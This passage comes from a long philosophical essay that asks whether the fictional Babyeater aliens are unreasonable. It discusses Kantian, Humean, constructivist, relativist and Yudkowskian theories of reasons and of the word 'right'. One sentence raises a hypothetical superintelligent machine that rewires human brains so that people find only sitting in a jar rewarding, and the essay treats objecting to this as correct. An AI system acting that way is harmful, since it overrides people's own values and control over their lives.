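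Some Kantians think reason requires more than logical consistency. *Practical Reason Not as Such* (Walden 2018) mentions Julia Markovits, who thinks it requires something like what Kant called "systematic unity" among our values. But Caligula subordinates everything to one aim, so his values are already more unified than most people's. *How We Can Be Free* (Korsgaard 2024) argues that action by its nature requires conforming to both the principle of taking the means to one's ends and the categorical imperative, so that Caligula could not rely on the first and dismiss the second. But he could still ask why his principle has to be a law for everybody.

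If the Kantians refuse to call reflection adequate until it reaches a moral conclusion, they can be accused of redefinition, as Chappell was. They have to identify a question that Caligula cannot answer. So far they have found one that he answers badly, which doesn't show that his answer is incoherent.

### Smith's ideal agent

Michael Smith, an Australian philosopher, starts from what agents can do, and not from how they reflect. Smith, in *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, a lecture he gave in 2018, looks for standards that apply to every rational agent, including any extraterrestrials. He thinks of an agent as something that can learn about the world and realise its desires. Agents can be better or worse at this, just as parasites can be better or worse at living off their hosts, and ranking them requires no moral assumptions. His argument has five main steps:

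1. An ideal agent has and exercises both capacities as *robustly* as possible, so that its success does not depend on what it happens to want or what its world happens to be like.
2. Some desires conflict with this. An agent who wants to believe that grass is red cannot satisfy the desire and also know that grass is green. An ideal agent therefore needs a stronger desire not to interfere with its own learning.
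3. An agent's present choices can also damage its later capacities, so an ideal agent needs strong desires to maintain them and not to interfere with their use.
4. Each agent is vulnerable to other agents in much the same way as its later self is vulnerable to its present self.
5. Ideal agents must therefore have strong desires to help all agents acquire and keep these capacities, and not to interfere with anyone's exercise of them.

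Eating a child destroys all of the child's capacities, even under anaesthetic, so Smith's argument fits the Babyeaters better than an argument about agony does. He also finds a different fault in them than Chappell does. On his account, an ideal agent may want to believe that grass is red, as long as a stronger desire prevents it from acting on that want. An ideal Babyeater might keep some desire to eat children, but its desires to help and not to interfere would be stronger. The actual Babyeaters are less than fully reasonable because they lack the desires to help and not to interfere.

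A prudent Babyeater can accept the first three steps, which concern only its own capacities. It can resist when Smith moves on to other agents. If my success depends on what you want, it is better for me that *you* want to help me, but this does not tell us what I should want. Smith answers that nobody can be an ideal agent alone. Neighbours who merely happen to feel friendly leave an agent vulnerable, because they might easily have felt otherwise. The agent is safer among neighbours who would be open to rational criticism for interfering, and who would control themselves for that reason. He concludes that an ideal agent's neighbours must themselves be ideal, and that all of them must have the same desires to help and not to interfere.

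The alien might say that adult Babyeaters already give each other this security, since they live in peace and honour would restrain anyone tempted to attack. But every adult was once a child in the pen, and very few children leave it alive. By Smith's measure, the alien's own capacities were extremely fragile then, and it could ignore this only by starting the count at adulthood. It would do better to ask why Smith's measure requires an ideal agent to succeed in so many merely possible circumstances, rather than just in its actual ones.

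In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) gives up his earlier argument that rational agents' desires would converge, and tries to justify the measure. He compares his ideal agent with a Humean one who is informed, coherent and self-controlled. Neither theory posits anything beyond the natural world, but the Humean's ideal agent can count on success only if its neighbours have compatible desires, are weak enough to dominate, or live out of reach. Smith thinks even Humeans should see this as a strong reason to prefer his theory, though he admits he has not shown it to be the best one possible. A Humean may reply that having more secure ideal agents does not make a theory of what people have reason to do more likely to be true.

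Michael Bukowski raises two further objections. He argues that Smith's arguments about what ideal agents must desire rest on indefensible premises, and that Smith cannot show why those desires should have any authority for the rest of us. *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* tries to answer both objections on Smith's behalf.

### Why be an agent?

The philosopher David Enoch, in *Agency, shmagency* (2006), raised the question of authority for constitutivism in general. He imagined a *shmagent*, a being very like an agent but without the aim or commitment that constitutes agency. If we tell the shmagent that it is not really acting, it replies that it is happy with "schmactions", which are like actions except that they lack this aim. Anyone who plays chess has to follow its rules, but the rules are not a reason to play chess rather than a slightly different game. Enoch argued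 that constitutivists similarly need a reason to be an agent, which the nature of agency cannot provide.

A Babyeater could give this reply. If we told it that acting commits it to valuing every reflective being, it could say that it would rather do something almost the same as acting, which has let it build starships and doesn't require it to stop eating its children.

The best answer is that the shmagent is already an agent when it asks the question. A person can decline a game of chess and do something else, but nobody can choose from outside agency whether to be an agent. Someone who asks for a reason to be one is looking for reasons and is prepared to be guided by them, which is what agents do. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, also thinks philosophers have overestimated Enoch's objection, though he argues that both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's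 standard comes from. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, goes further and argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if there were no reason to be an agent, just as a man who had no reason to become a father may still have reasons as a father.

These replies seem to meet the demand for a prior reason to be an agent, but they are less useful against the Babyeaters. Anyone who asks for such a reason must already do whatever asking requires, which may include weighing considerations and caring whether the answer is correct. The Babyeaters already do all this. If agency also requires a commitment to every reflective being, Korsgaard and Smith have to show that the aliens have made this commitment without noticing. The fact that the aliens ask questions doesn't show this, so Korsgaard and Smith have to return to their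 own arguments, and the alien had replies to both.

Enoch's objection may also count against Humeans. Leffler's *Rationality, Shmationality* applies it to attempts to derive the requirements of coherence from the nature of agency. Street similarly says that nobody counts as taking herself to have a conclusive reason for an end unless she also sees a reason to take the necessary means, and a shmagent could ask why it should care about that.

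### What both sides assume

Korsgaard and Street are both *constructivists*, who think that what is valuable for someone depends on what follows from the point of view of a creature that already values things. According to Walden, they also agree that an agent's reasons can come only from practical reason "as such", which is the same in every possible agent, or from the attitudes that the particular agent happens to have. On this assumption, if practical reason as such does not rule out the winnowing, whether the Babyeaters have reason to reject it depends entirely on what they happen to value.

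Walden thinks this leaves something out. He describes Igor, a man who grew up in an honour culture and challenges anyone who insults him to a duel. Igor's upbringing has shaped which options he sees, so he never thinks of making a conciliatory joke, and he does not decide on a duel by listing and comparing his options. Walden compares such habits of thought to the grammar of a language. Speakers did not choose their grammar and cannot easily change it, and it shapes how they speak without determining what they say. He thinks having a particular kind of body affects practical reasoning in a similar way.

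Walden argues that these features help determine what reasons Igor has. Igor values his honour, but a duel is not strictly necessary to preserve it. He might persuade everyone that duelling is foolish, or find some clever way to humiliate his rival. So his values and the rules of logic don't establish that he has a reason to fight. Walden thinks Igor does have one, given the options his upbringing leaves open to him.

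The Babyeaters fit this description well. For a parent raised to think of mercy as treason, sparing a child may never come up as an option. In that case, much of what leads the aliens to eat their young is neither an intrinsic desire nor a feature of reason as such, and the original puzzle described them too simply. But this does not help to show that they are unreasonable. If anything, Walden's view suggests that their upbringing gives them reasons to continue. He does distinguish morality from mere custom, because a society with a morality criticizes its rules and tends to revise them. Babyeaters who did this might give up the winnowing. He accepts, however, that such moralities can differ greatly between communities, and that his account will not provide reasons for any objective one.

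Walden also points out that even if the Kantians were right, many moral questions would remain open. Someone who knows that she must always treat humanity as an end may still not know whether to break one man's arm to save fifty others from death. An early Babyeater with a hundred children in the pen and food for only one could have accepted everything Korsgaard says and still not known what to do. Its descendants do not face that problem, because they can choose to have fewer children.

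## The view that the aliens make no error of reason

Chappell and the Kantians both think the Babyeaters have failed at something that reason requires, but both had trouble showing what the failure is without assuming that it exists. Philosophers in the Humean tradition instead accept claim 2, that the Babyeaters are fully reasonable, so they need to explain how anyone can still condemn the winnowing.

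### Hume's two tests

In *Of liberty and necessity* and the sections that follow it in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume attacked the common idea that people are virtuous when their reason masters their passions. By "passion" he meant any desire, aversion or emotion. He thought we learn from reasoning only how ideas relate to one another and what causes what, and that this knowledge doesn't move someone who is indifferent to the things it concerns. A merchant, for example, totals his accounts because he wants to settle his debts and buy things. Hume also argued that if reason alone can't start an action, it can't prevent one either, because only a contrary impulse could hold back a passion.

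Hume supported this with a second argument, which bears more directly on the aliens. A belief is false when it misrepresents the world, but Hume thought a passion doesn't represent anything. His anger, like his thirst or his height, is a state he is in, and it doesn't refer to anything beyond itself. He concluded that a passion can't be false and therefore can't be contrary to reason.

Hume allowed that a passion can be called unreasonable in two kinds of case. Someone may fear or hope for a thing that does not exist, or may choose means that will not achieve the end. Strictly speaking, the fault in both cases lies in a judgment, and the passion gives way once the person corrects it. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it when he learns that it isn't. Without such a mistake there is nothing to correct, even in someone who prefers "the destruction of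 the whole world to the scratching of my finger". Hume said it would be just as consistent with reason to accept his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, so he did not think that reason favours selfishness either.

Some possible Babyeaters would fail these tests. One might want the winnowing only because it thought the tribe would otherwise starve, and another might believe the children feel nothing. Both would be wrong about the facts and should lose the desire when they learn the truth, as the man did with the fruit. The aliens in the story make neither mistake. They know they could have fewer children, they hear the children protest, and they want the winnowing anyway. They have not chosen poor means either, since they value the winnowing for its own sake and can carry it out. By Hume's tests, there is nothing wrong with their reason.

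Hume's explanation for why this is so hard to believe is that some passions disturb the mind so little that people mistake them for conclusions of reason. His examples of these calm passions include benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children. So when a human calmly judges that eating a child is contrary to reason, Hume would say that an instinct is at work. A Babyeater may feel just as calm about the winnowing and may find mercy plainly irrational. This weakens any argument that relies on how obvious the irrationality seems, though it doesn't prove that the human is wrong, because an instinct can agree with the truth.

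Hume's claim that a passion represents nothing is the doubtful step in his argument. Anger is usually about something, such as an insult, and the Babyeaters' desire comes with the thought that the winnowing is good. If that thought is a false belief and the desire depends on it, the aliens fail the first of Hume's tests. Parfit and Chappell would say roughly this. A Humean can answer that the thought merely expresses the desire, or that there is no fact about the winnowing's value for the aliens to get wrong. Either answer may be correct, but comparing anger to thirst doesn't establish either one.

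### Williams on the reasons an agent can reach

The British philosopher Bernard Williams developed a subtler version of the view in *Internal and external reasons*, first published in 1979. The crude Humean theory is that people have a reason to do whatever would satisfy one of their desires. Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and thinks the petrol in front of him is gin. The man's mistake explains why he might mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, but it would be odd to say that he has a reason to. Williams therefore excluded desires that depend on false beliefs, and allowed that someone ignorant of a relevant fact can have a reason without knowing it.

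Williams also took a broad view of what can give someone a reason. An agent's "motivational set" includes loyalties, projects, emotional habits and dispositions to value things, and these don't have to be selfish. Besides finding means to ends, deliberation can involve fitting two plans into one day, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, working out what would make for an entertaining evening, or imagining an outcome so vividly that one no longer wants it. *Internalism from the ethnographic stance* (Queloz 2024) gives the condition in the wording Williams came to prefer: an agent has a reason to do something only if a sound deliberative route leads to it from the agent's motivational set. Philosophers call this view *internalism* about reasons. A reason that an agent had regardless of any such route would be an *external* reason.

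Williams took his main example from Henry James's story about Owen Wingrave, whose family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If his family say he has a reason to enlist, and would still say so if they knew that nothing he cares about could lead him to enlist, they are claiming that he has an external reason.

Williams argued against such claims by appealing to how reasons explain what people do. He held that a reason for acting must be one that someone could act on. The alleged reason to enlist cannot explain anything Owen does while it doesn't move him. It could if he came to believe he had that reason and so acquired a new motive, but it matters how he came to believe it. If he believed it only because his family's speeches stirred him, that would not show that he had recognised a reason. For the claim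 to hold, he must be able to reach the belief by deliberating correctly. But he has no motive to deliberate from, because if any of his present motives could lead him by sound deliberation to enlist, he would already have an internal reason to do so. Williams concluded that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent, or misleading ways of saying something else, such as that things would be better if Owen enlisted.

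A human who tells the Babyeaters that they have a reason to spare their children is much like the Wingraves, who tell Owen that he has a reason to enlist. Most readers side with Owen, so the comparison is uncomfortable. A believer in external reasons will reply that a child's suffering is a real reason and family pride isn't. Williams expected this reply. He thought it would be hard to show that the Wingraves mean anything different by their false claim than the believer means by a true one. He also doubted that the Wingraves mean that rational deliberation would lead Owen to enlist.

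Chappell would object to Williams's idea of deliberating correctly. He could say that deliberating correctly includes recognising that a child's suffering is not worth wanting, whatever one cared about beforehand. Williams's argument does not rule this out. It shows that the alien would not arrive at this recognition by reasoning from its existing concerns, and Chappell never said that it would.

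Williams's condition does not guarantee that the Babyeaters have no reason to stop. They know friendship and honour, and an alien that imagined a child's situation vividly enough might come to see the child as a possible friend. Williams deliberately left the limits of deliberation vague, and saw no sharp line between rational thought and conversion. He also warned that we seldom know that someone couldn't reach a motive by any such process. In the puzzle, no argument would change the aliens' minds, but they could still have a reason to stop, because an agent may refuse to follow a sound route of deliberation that is open to it. They lack a reason, in Williams's sense, only if no such route exists.

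Queloz argues that internalism does not make people too interested in themselves. In Parfit's case, someone who runs to help a neighbour on the stairs thinks about the neighbour and not about her own motives. The neighbour's injury may count as a reason for her only because of what she cares about, even though her concern is not one of the things she thinks about. Queloz compares this to sight, since people need eyes in order to see, but their eyes do not appear in what they see. Williams also came to stress this point.

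In a later essay, "Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame", Williams described a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care, even when someone reminds him that she is his wife. We can call him ungrateful, inconsiderate, selfish or brutal, and say that things would be better if he were kinder. But if nothing he cares about could lead him to be kinder, Williams doubted that it adds anything to say he has a reason to be. In 1979 he had called the suggestion that such people are irrational "bluff". On this view, we can call the Babyeaters cruel, but their cruelty isn't a mistake in reasoning. Williams later conceded to Scanlon that a believer in external reasons could call such a man unreasonable without calling him irrational, though it is still open to question what "unreasonable" adds to "cruel".

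Internalism makes blame harder to understand. Williams sets out the difficulty in a passage quoted in Gardner's *Why Blame?*. We seem able to blame a man for neglecting his wife even though he has no motive to care about her. If blaming people implies that they had a reason to act differently, he must have had an external reason. Internalists deny that external reasons exist, so they must either withdraw the blame or explain it another way. Queloz reports Miranda Fricker's suggestion, developed from Williams's remarks, that we tell the man he has a reason in the hope of making it true. If he wants our respect, learning what we expect of him may give him the motive he lacked. This could work on a Babyeater only if it wanted human respect.

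### Street and the coherent torturer

Sharon Street defended Future Tuesday Indifference against Parfit and has also argued from evolution against values that exist independently of our attitudes. She offers a more systematic account of where reasons come from. Sebo (2009), in *What is Constructivism?*, summarises her constructivism as the view that people have a reason to do something if and only if they would recognise that reason after making their present judgments about reasons coherent. Unlike Korsgaard, Street thinks there is almost nothing that everyone must value. The main exception is taking the means to one's ends.

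Agents can still be wrong about their reasons on this view. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* discusses two of Street's examples. A woman who judges that she must get to Rome immediately has a reason to take a plane, even if she hasn't realised that only a plane will get her there in time. And someone with a nut allergy may judge that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili containing nuts, and also that she has conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. Her judgment about her life prevails because it is more deeply hers, in that it supports, and is supported by, far more of her other judgments about what she has reason to do.

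A Babyeater parent might feel some tenderness for one of its young. In most humans, that tenderness would fit with nearly everything else they value. For the alien, though, the winnowing is connected with loyalty, honour and friendship, and even with its word for "good". Making its values coherent would probably mean suppressing the tenderness, so Street's theory would give the parent a reason to eat the child rather than merely permit it.

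If the parent were evenly torn, it might have no reason either way. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* raises this difficulty with the example of a customer who judges both that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad and that she ought to have the salad rather than the soup. Street holds that judgments in such open conflict are not real judgments, so they create no reasons. The customer then seems to have no reason to choose either, which is odd because both would make a nice lunch. It would be odder still for a parent to have no reason either way about eating its child.

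The main objection to Street, though, is about agents whose values do not conflict. She accepts that the ideally coherent Caligula would have conclusive reason to torture people. Her theory can also leave people with too few reasons. Someone who could save a drowning child without losing anything, but sees no reason to, may not have one unless something else he values commits him to it.

A constructivist can reply that "Caligula has a reason to torture" only describes what follows from Caligula's values. It does not mean that there is anything good about the torture, or that anybody should let him continue. His victims have reasons to escape, and other people have reasons, based on their own values, to lock him up. None of them needs to show first that he has a reason to stop. Likewise, a starship crew can have reasons to rescue alien children without first showing that the aliens have a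 reason to stop eating them.

That seems a good answer to anyone who fears that Street's view licenses torture. It doesn't answer those who think that Caligula is making a mistake, and that his victims' agony counts against what he does whether or not he cares. Constructivists have to deny this. They can point out that calling him mistaken as well as cruel would not protect any victims, but the objection is about what is true. They can also say that the concession applies to hardly anyone we know of. Human torturers usually have families, excuses and some idea of decency, so making their values coherent might well give them reasons to stop. The Babyeaters are a harder case, because the values they would use to correct themselves developed from the practice we want them to give up.

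### Harman's visitors from space

The reply on Street's behalf assumes that we can condemn agents without supposing that they have a reason to change. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman tried to work out which moral judgments we can make about such agents in "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975). He imagines intelligent beings from outer space who land on Earth with no concern for human life or happiness. The fact that an act would hurt one of us gives them no reason to avoid it. Harman thinks it would be odd to say that these beings ought not to hurt us, or that it would be wrong of them to attack. We would resist them and regard them as terrible enemies whom we might have to destroy.

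Harman makes the same point about a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who is assigned to kill a bank manager, Bernard J. Ortcutt. The killer was raised to honour members of the "family" and despise everyone else, and he would laugh at any moral argument against the job. We can call him a criminal and send the police after him, but Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that he ought not to kill Ortcutt.

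Harman uses the term *inner judgments* for judgments that someone ought or ought not to do something, or that it is right or wrong *of* that person to do it. He holds that they imply that the agent has reasons to comply and that the speaker endorses those reasons, whereas calling someone evil or an enemy does not. Harman thinks this explains why "it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews" sounds too weak. He argues that the size of the crime doesn't explain it, because one can imagine an admirer of Stalin who believes that Stalin ordered mass killings in anguish, to prevent something even worse. "It was wrong of him" sounds normal when said of Stalin as this admirer imagines him, because such a man would have been open to moral considerations.

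"Ought" also has uses that Harman does not restrict. Detectives waiting for a killer can say that he ought to arrive soon, meaning that they expect him, or that he ought to use the back door, meaning that it would be the sensible way in. They can also say that gangsters ought not to kill people, if they mean that the killing is a terrible state of affairs. In this sense, we can say that the Babyeaters ought not to eat their children. We can also say that what they do is wrong, as long as we don't say that it is wrong of them.

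On Harman's view, the aliens' indifference prevents us from saying that they ought to stop the winnowing, though we can still judge it terrible and decide to fight it. He also gives up claim 1. He thinks inner judgments depend on an implicit agreement among people who intend to live by certain principles as long as others do, and there is no reason to expect every reasonable being to have joined the same agreement. His argument does not support claim 2, however, because he takes that claim for granted. He openly assumes, against the Kantians, that being rational is not enough to give someone moral motives.

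The evidence from language is not very strong. Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, argues that telling the gangster that he ought not to kill Ortcutt is pointless but not senseless. It would be senseless to tell a car that it ought not to have hit a pedestrian, because a car can't respond to judgments about what it ought to do. But if we told the gangster that he ought to kill Ortcutt, he would understand and agree, and if that sentence makes sense, so does its denial. The denial can also have a point when we are talking to someone else. Lomasky imagines an ardent Kantian who is upset about the murder but worries that the killer has made a promise. It could help him to hear that the killer ought not to do it. Similarly, a human wondering whether to respect Babyeater customs might find it helpful to hear that the aliens ought to stop.

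Harman could accept all this and still hold that different agents are subject to different moral demands. In *What is Moral Relativism?*, Harman (1978) says that only *ultimate* differences matter. In England one should drive on the left and in France on the right, but both rules follow from a single demand to drive on the side that local law and custom require. One could likewise say that the early Babyeaters were under the same demand as humans to keep the community alive, but had too little food. Their descendants do not have that excuse, so if they are under no demand to spare their young, the difference between them and humans is ultimate.

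Something must explain why a demand applies to humans and not to Babyeaters. One might object that any general principle that explains this is itself a moral demand on both. Harman considers this objection and still thinks his view is coherent. A relativist can answer that a principle can specify who is subject to a demand without requiring anyone to do anything.

Harman later used the case of the space visitors to test whether someone is intuitively a relativist. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, he describes asking students to suppose that Martians land on Earth, that no human weapon can hurt them, and that they do not care about human beings and have no reason to refrain from harming them. He asked whether it would be wrong of the Martians to harm people, and the students' answers took three forms.

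- Some said no. Harman takes this as strong evidence that they are relativists.
- Some said yes, and added that the Martians have a moral reason not to harm people. When Harman reminded them that the Martians were supposed to have no reason whatsoever, they withdrew both statements. He is inclined to think that only a relativist could respond like this.
- Some also said yes, but when he gave them the reminder, they replied that they had thought he meant no reason of self-interest. They could not see how the Martians could lack a moral reason. Harman takes this as strong evidence that they are not relativists.

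The students who refused to give way were resisting the way Harman set up the case, and they had a point. A storyteller can stipulate what Martians care about but, if Parfit is right, not what they have reason to do. The students who backed down may not have been relativists. They may have given in because they had never distinguished between caring about something and having a reason to care about it.

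None of the students said that the Martians have no reason to refrain but would still be acting wrongly. Harman's test rules out this answer because it assumes that moral demands apply only to those who have strong reasons to obey them.

### Foot's amoral man

The British philosopher Philippa Foot defended that missing answer in 1972. *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* begins with Kant's distinction between two kinds of imperative. A hypothetical imperative depends on what someone wants or on what is in their interest, while a categorical imperative applies whatever they want. If we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train home, and then learn that he isn't going home, we withdraw the advice. But we don't withdraw a moral judgment when we learn that the person it concerns doesn't care about morality.

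Foot accepts this difference but thinks it proves very little, since the rules of etiquette work the same way. They require a guest to answer a third-person invitation in the third person, even if he thinks the rule is nonsense. If a club secretary tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room, the secretary won't take it back on hearing that the member is about to resign and doesn't care what the club thinks of him. Nobody infers that the guest or the member must have a reason to comply. So the fact that moral rules apply to people regardless of what they want does not show that everyone has a reason to follow them.

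Foot looked for what morality was supposed to have that etiquette lacks, and could not find it. People call moral demands inescapable, but the rules of etiquette are inescapable too, in the sense that the guest's reply is still rude if he doesn't care about them. She suspected that strict moral teaching leaves people feeling that they *have* to obey, and that they mistake this feeling for a special kind of necessity. The feeling may be no better evidence of such necessity than a sensation of falling is evidence that one is moving. She thought that to be irrational is to defeat one's own purposes, which an immoral person need not do. Someone who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency".

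If Foot is right, we can say without misusing language that the Babyeaters ought not to eat their children, even though they may be perfectly rational to ignore this. She keeps claims 2, 3 and 4 and gives up only claim 1. On her view, the aliens lose even the limited veto that Harman left them, because "ought" does not imply that they have a reason to comply.

Many of Foot's readers feared that her comparison of morality with etiquette would destroy morality. She replied that good people do not need a special moral necessity to motivate them. A charitable person wants to relieve suffering and an honest one wants to live openly with his neighbours, and these are not ulterior motives. During the siege of Leningrad, the citizens' devotion was all that protected them from the German army, and they were not troubled by the thought that they might have lacked it. Foot suggested that moral people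 should think of themselves as volunteers fighting together for liberty and justice. She later abandoned this position, and *Volunteers and Conscripts* (2020) treats it as her early alternative to unconditional moral demands.

The Babyeaters are less like Foot's amoral man than they first appear. He rejects a set of rules and has none to replace it, while they have rules of their own and have been willing to sacrifice a great deal for them, so they are volunteers too. Their rules presumably apply to outsiders just as ours do, so a Babyeater could say that humans ought to eat their children, and would not take this back on learning that humans don't want to. The comparison with etiquette explains how this claim and the opposite human claim can each be legitimate under its own rules, but it gives humans no grounds for saying that theirs is the true one.

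## Views that judge the aliens by our own standards

Like Foot, Yudkowsky and expressivist philosophers start from standards that humans happen to have, but they deny that this gives the human and alien verdicts equal standing. On both views, a human can say that eating babies is wrong without adding "for humans", whether or not the aliens agree.

### "Right" as the name of a fixed standard

*The Meaning of Right* (Yudkowsky, 2008) begins with how a mind comes to label things "right". Suppose a child is tied to a railway track and flipping a switch would stop the train. Flipping the switch is right, so pulling a string that flips the switch is right, and so is pressing a button that pulls the string. Rightness passes backwards from effects to causes. Yudkowsky imagines a simple machine that starts from situations in which the child lives and labels the actions that lead to them. Replacing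 the machine's label with what it stands for would give "leads to the child living".

For a human, the replacement would be enormously long. It would cover whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and in control of their own lives, whether justice was done, and much else, including the arguments that would change a person's mind if she heard them. Nobody could write all this down, and the people who use it don't know most of what is in it. Yudkowsky calls it a computation and thinks the word "right" refers to it.

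Yudkowsky thinks moral judgments can be true or false in the same way as judgments about remainders. A group of objects can have a remainder even if only minds work it out. He imagines people whose brains automatically register the remainder when a group is divided by five, so that 17 stones and 2 stones look alike to them in this respect. Anyone who said that 17 stones leave a remainder of 3 instead of 2 would be mistaken, even though the remainder is not an extra physical ingredient like electric charge.

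The answer then depends on whether the standard changes when people do. "Sexy" could mean attractive to whoever is judging, or attractive by one particular standard, no matter who is judging. Yudkowsky understands "right" in the second way.

Philosophers call a term like this a *rigid designator*, because it refers to the same thing in every possible situation we use it to describe. "Everest" is a rigid designator but "the highest mountain on Earth" is not, because if Everest crumbled until K2 stood above it, K2 would be the highest mountain on Earth but would not be Everest. A surveyor might still have introduced the name by deciding to call the highest mountain "Everest", whichever it turned out to be. His description would then have fixed what the name refers to without becoming part of its meaning.

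Chappell's 2011 summary of the theory relies on this distinction. The speaker's deepest values, perhaps after some idealisation, play the same role as the surveyor's description, in that they select a standard that can be stated without any reference to them.

This explains why eating babies would not become right if we came to like it. Yudkowsky imagines that someone slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people. He might then kill, but it would not be right, because the standard he refers to concerns whether anyone died, not what he wants. If a pill gave every human the Babyeaters' values, we would eat our children and call it "right". But we are describing this possibility in the language we speak now, and by the standard that "right" now names, it would be wrong. Chappell added that a version of himself with a killer's values would speak a slightly different language, in which "murder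 is right" would be true.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simpler summary of Yudkowsky's position, that "I should do X" means that I would attempt to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky replied in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) that Ord had misunderstood it. Full information might only make the killer who took the pill more efficient, so on Ord's version he should kill.

Chappell counted it as a virtue of Yudkowsky's theory that we can't do good merely by giving people desires that are easy to satisfy. Another participant in the 2011 discussion imagined a superintelligent machine that rewires our brains so that we find only sitting in a jar rewarding. People object to this prospect, and on Yudkowsky's theory they are right to, because they value love, discovery and so on, not the satisfaction of whatever they might come to want.

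### The alien word for "good"

Yudkowsky applied the theory to the Babyeaters in a LessWrong discussion called *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*. He said that humans and Babyeaters are talking about two different subjects rather than disagreeing about one, and that the translation software mistranslates the alien word as "morality". With a better translation, the two species would agree about what is moral and about what is, in the aliens' sense, babyeating. They would differ only in which of these facts move them to act.

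On this view, therefore, the Babyeaters make no mistake about morality, and they needn't be unreasonable. Morality doesn't have to answer to them either, because they have never expressed an opinion about whether eating babies is wrong. Yudkowsky rejects claim 1 because he thinks no argument would move every possible mind.

Another participant parodied the point about translation. An English speaker who thinks morality is about protecting freedoms could say that Spaniards, who care more about family and duty, are talking about something else, and that dictionaries are wrong to translate *ética* as "ethics". A defender of slavery could have said the same about abolitionists. We would reject both claims and say that in each case the two sides mean the same thing by the word.

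Yudkowsky can answer that humans share much of their psychology, so we have good reason to expect that their standards would largely agree if fully worked out. The Spaniards and the English speaker are then probably using slightly different approximations to one standard. This is plausible for most human quarrels, but it is a claim about psychology that could be false. If some slaveholder's values differed fundamentally from the abolitionists', Yudkowsky would have to say that the slaveholder had never been wrong about the morality of slavery, only interested in another subject. Chappell's main complaint, that the theory rules out real moral disagreement, starts from cases like this.

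Some readers thought that Yudkowsky was a relativist without admitting it. They said that, of countless possible standards, the one he calls "right" is special only because human brains contain it. If a Babyeater asked why anyone should follow our standard instead of its own, they argued, we could only say that we prefer ours. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be relativism, but denied that it was his view. His reason for saving children is that they should live, be happy and have fun, which doesn't refer to humans. He thought human psychology explains why people find this reason compelling, but is not part of what makes saving children right.

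One critic accepted all this but still thought the disagreement was only about words. A relativist calls any standard a morality if it would motivate some agent after full reflection, while Yudkowsky reserves the word for the standard that motivates humans. Someone else replied that a relativist who tells each species to follow its own collective will has adopted one moral rule for the whole universe, and Yudkowsky's supporters could see no reason to adopt that rule rather than a better one. This reply works against a relativist who thinks the Babyeaters ought to keep eating babies, but not against one who only observes that different species follow different standards. That second relativist and Yudkowsky seem to agree about the facts.

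### Can we be wrong about our deepest values?

Yudkowsky's theory leaves plenty of room for moral error. He regards his present values as an approximation to those he would hold if he had heard all the arguments, and an approximation can be bad. He says our ancestors were mistaken to think they should enslave defeated enemies. He also discusses someone who finds interracial marriage disgusting and treats this disgust as a moral intuition. Yudkowsky answers that no general rule requires us to obey our intuitions, and argues that such a marriage hurts nobody if both partners consent. If the person's own standard, worked out in full, gives weight to that argument and none to the disgust, he has been wrong by his own standard, much as someone who knows the rules of arithmetic can still add up a bill incorrectly.

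Chappell thinks this is not enough, and the surveyor example helps to show why. The surveyor knows that Everest is the highest mountain before he has measured any peaks, because he has decided to give that name to the highest mountain, though he may not know which mountain that is. On Yudkowsky's theory, a person can likewise know that her fundamental values are right before any moral reflection, though she may not know what they are. Chappell finds it implausible that anyone could know this so easily.

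One participant in the 2011 discussion replied that people have poor insight into themselves and can be mistaken about what they ultimately value. Chappell accepted this, but it is a different kind of error, since someone can be wrong about what her deepest values are even if those values cannot themselves be wrong. Another reader said that Chappell had left out the computation needed to work out what our values imply. He answered similarly that this computation is hard and so allows for more error and more apparent disagreement, but not among hypothetical people who have already worked everything out.

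The commenter who first raised the veto accepted infallibility in principle but denied that it matters in practice. The commenter argued that an artificial intelligence with one simple goal and the ability to read its own code could be certain about what is "right", in the sense its goal gives the word. No human can be this certain, because humans deceive themselves and their values grow more complicated the more they think about them. This fairly answers the worry that the theory will make people smug. But Chappell objected that the theory misdescribes what we mean by "right", which could be true even if the theory made nobody smugger.

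Another reply was that knowing one's fundamental values are right just means knowing that one has some values and not others. Chappell thought this confirmed that the theory had changed the subject, because a person who wonders whether her deepest values are right is not wondering whether she has them.

Chappell called his objection a variation on the *open-question argument*, which the British philosopher G. E. Moore made famous in 1903. Whatever natural property someone proposes as the meaning of "good", such as being pleasant, it still seems sensible to ask whether a thing with that property is good. Moore inferred that the property and goodness are not the same. Yudkowsky answers that the question seems open only because nobody can spell out what "good" stands for. If we could, "Why is happiness good?" would mean "Why is happiness on a list that includes happiness?" He compares this to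 asking why 4 equals 4, which leaves nothing to explain, unlike asking why 2 + 2 equals 4.

That is a good reply to Moore, since two words can refer to the same thing without our knowing it. People used the names "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" for centuries before anyone knew that both were Venus. The reply is less effective against Chappell, who asks us to imagine a person who *has* spelled everything out and still wonders whether her values are right. Yudkowsky has to say that she is confused. One participant could not accept this, despite doubting that objective morality exists and so having no obvious stake in defending Chappell. The participant questioned whether values that survived ideal reflection would be the right ones, and thought that allowing for such doubts would mean retreating quite far from Yudkowsky's position.

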